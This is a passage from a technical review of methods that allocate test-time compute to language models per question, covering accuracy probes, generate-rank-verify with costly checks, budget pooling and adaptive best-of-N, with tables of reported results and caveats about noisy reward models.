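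A small trained neural network, called a probe, predicts accuracy. It takes a numerical representation of the question, the question's length and the strategy's settings, and outputs the probability that the strategy's final answer will be correct. The system uses the strategy with the highest predicted utility. Suppose the utility penalty for best-of-16 is 0.10 larger than for a single sample, in units of accuracy. If the probe predicts that best-of-16 would raise accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93 on one question and from 0.20 to 0.45 on another, the system draws one completion for the first question and 16 for the second.

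To label the probe's training data, Huang and colleagues ran each strategy repeatedly on mathematics problems with known answers and recorded how often its final answer was right. The labels therefore reflect the effect of scoring errors. If the reward model tends to pick wrong completions on some type of question, best-of-N gets low labels there, and the probe can learn to avoid best-of-N on those questions.

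The main test used only one small generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and one large dataset of mathematics problems, NuminaMath-CoT. Choosing a strategy for each question gave better trade-offs between accuracy, token use and time than any fixed strategy. The system often chose beam search when the penalties on tokens and time were low, and moved to lighter methods as the penalties rose.

For open-ended tasks such as dialogue, Huang and colleagues suggest that reward-model scores could stand in for accuracy. A probe trained on those scores would predict them with the inflation caused by the winner's curse. The system would then spend too much compute on extra completions, as in the earlier Gaussian example. More training data would only make the probe better at predicting the inflated scores.

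### Ranking completions for a costly check

A reliable verifier, such as a large hidden test suite, is sometimes available but expensive to run. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) uses a cheap, noisy reward model to decide which completions to check first. The system submits only a completion that passes the reliable check, so the reward model's errors increase spending without reducing accuracy.

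They first work out the best policy for a system that knows how scores relate to correctness. Let h be the probability that a completion is correct given its score, c_g the cost of generating and scoring it, and c_v the cost of a reliable check. The system should check a completion if h is above a break-even level τ, which solves

c_v × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × c_g.

The lowest possible average cost of finding a correct answer is then c_v/τ. More generally, if a share q of completions score above some cut-off, and a share s both score above it and are correct, checking every completion above the cut-off costs an average of (c_g + c_v × q)/s per correct answer.

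With the three-grade scorer from the running example and a generation cost of 1, the average costs are:

| Cost of one check | Check every completion | Check high and medium grades | Check only high grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 70.0 | 34.1 | 31.3 |

When each check costs 10, τ is just under 0.53, and 53% of medium-graded completions are correct, so checking them is barely worthwhile. When each check costs 20, τ rises to 0.64 and only high-graded completions are worth checking. With checks at 10 each, a perfect scorer would lower the average cost to 13.3, so this scorer's errors add about 40% to that.

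A real system doesn't have access to h or the distribution of scores. ADAP, a method from Dughmi and colleagues, works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates a new batch, adds it to the pool of unchecked completions and checks the highest-scored ones in the pool, stopping as soon as one passes. It uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be calibrated.

The researchers prove that ADAP's average cost is at most 154 times the lowest possible cost if a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct. This bound is too large to be reassuring in practice, but it holds for both easy and hard questions. They also show that no method can guarantee any such constant without some assumption about the scores.

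The tests of ADAP used problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They included only problems for which at least one of 512 stored completions was correct. Each check took as much compute as ten completions.

| | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 27 | 83 |
| Reward model's average AUC within a problem | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Completions generated per problem | 274 | 140 |
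| Completions checked per problem | 155 | 61 |
| Success rate of ADAP | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate of the best fixed plan at the same cost | 74.4% | 88.0% |

The mathematics reward model ranked completions only slightly better than chance, and ADAP had to check more than half of them. Dughmi and colleagues also compared ADAP with an idealized policy that was given every problem's solve rate, sorted the problems into groups by difficulty and assigned each group the smallest budget that would have worked. With five groups, this policy needed a 13% smaller budget than ADAP on mathematics and a 7% larger one on programming. ADAP did about as well without any advance information about difficulty.

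The 100% success rates depend on the choice of problems. The researchers dropped 33 of the 60 HMMT problems because they had no correct stored completions. ADAP would continue forever on a problem that the generator can't solve, so a deployed system needs a compute limit.

The costly check must also be very accurate. Suppose only 0.2% of the completions it checks are correct, and it passes all of those plus 1% of the wrong ones. Five out of six accepted completions would then be wrong.

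### Stopping early and moving the budget

With an accept-or-reject verifier, a system that submits a random accepted completion gains nothing by drawing more once it has one. It can stop there, as in the CodeContests simulation described earlier, or use the remaining budget on questions that still have no accepted answer. Iyengar tested the second option with a version of SPLIT that also updates its estimates after each rejection. This version draws the next completion for the question, and from the generator, with the best chance of a correct acceptance per unit of cost. The table gives success rates on new CodeContests problems.

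| Average budget per problem | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed SPLIT plan | 2.9% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Pooled budget, updated plan | 3.2% | 7.8% | 11.6% | 16.0% |

The average gain was 0.56 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.80), enough to match the best fixed configuration chosen in hindsight. About two thirds of the gain came from stopping early and pooling the compute this saved. The rest came from updating the plan and could be due to chance. There was little to gain here because the generators never solved most of the problems.

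Pooling is fairly safe on CodeContests because the public tests rarely accept a wrong program. With a more lenient verifier, pooling shifts the budget towards the questions where an accepted completion is least likely to be correct. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, a completion accepted on the eighth draw was correct only 21% of the time.

*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) also moves compute between questions by estimating their difficulty during sampling, so it doesn't need a predictor trained in advance.

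When a reward model gives numerical scores, there is no acceptance to tell the system to stop. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch and then decide whether to draw a second. They estimate the rank u of the best score so far, meaning the share of the generator's completions for that prompt that would score lower. Drawing N more completions raises the top rank by an average of

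N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

The expected gain in rank from eight more completions is 0.104 if the best rank so far is 0.80, but only 0.009 if it is 0.95. If the penalty for drawing a second batch is equivalent to 0.02, the system draws it at 0.80 and stops at 0.95. The predicted penalty depends on how long the first batch took, since a slow first batch often means that the second will be slow too.

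In simulations where only the number of completions mattered, the method matched the average rank from best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer completions. Knowing the ranks exactly would have saved 25.0%. But a high rank means only that the reward model scored a completion above most others. One reward model described earlier gave its top tenth of scores to a group of completions of which only 10% were correct. With that scorer, a policy that keeps sampling until it reaches a rank of 0.95 would nearly always submit a completion from that group.

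Other methods intervene before a completion is finished. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) has the generator predict its final score and remaining length at every token, and the system uses these predictions to decide whether to continue, abandon or add attempts. The generator is trained to predict a learned verifier's scores rather than correctness, because the system also selects by score. Its predictions can therefore repeat the verifier's mistakes. At the end of generation, the three models tested rated between 13% and 31% of wrong answers as more likely right than wrong. The method still beat majority voting by 1.2 to 5.3 points on a mix of four mathematics benchmarks, with similar or less compute.

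Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, let a language model choose the reasoning tools and search method for each problem. A process reward model guided the search and picked the final answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% to 65.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, but the gains were smaller on the hardest problems, where the reward model sometimes ranked plausible wrong solutions too highly. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the system reached 81.4%, but several fixed configurations did too, so the benefit was avoiding the search for a good configuration.

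### Labels, compute and changes of generator

The main methods also differ in what a developer has to supply:

| | Labels needed in advance | Extra work for each question | If the generator changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | Correctness of every pilot completion | None | Run a new pilot |
| Accuracy probe | Results of repeated runs of every strategy | One quick prediction | Collect new results and retrain |
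| Generate-rank-verify | None | Many reliable checks | No change if higher scores still mean better completions |

SPLIT's pilot for CodeContests used 70 problems, with 32 completions per problem from each of three generators, for a total of 6,720 labels. Software can produce that many by running tests, but it would be a lot of work for human experts. The calculations take little compute, and Iyengar ran all the experiments on a laptop. The pilot has to resemble the real workload, though, because SPLIT cannot detect when the questions have become harder or the verifier more lenient.

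A probe needs even more data, since its training set has to cover many questions and every available strategy. Jacobson and colleagues point out that the predictor from Damani and colleagues needs retraining for each new domain, generator, decoding strategy or budget. But a probe can distinguish between questions before the system samples any completions for them.

Generate-rank-verify handles change best because it starts afresh on every question, but it needs reliable checks for each one. At 61 checks per programming problem, it would use as many checks as SPLIT's whole pilot after about 110 problems. The checks must also work on new questions. The HMMT experiment compared answers with the published solutions, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The method fits programming tasks with hidden tests and formal proofs with a checker much better, because those checks can exist before anyone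 knows the solution.
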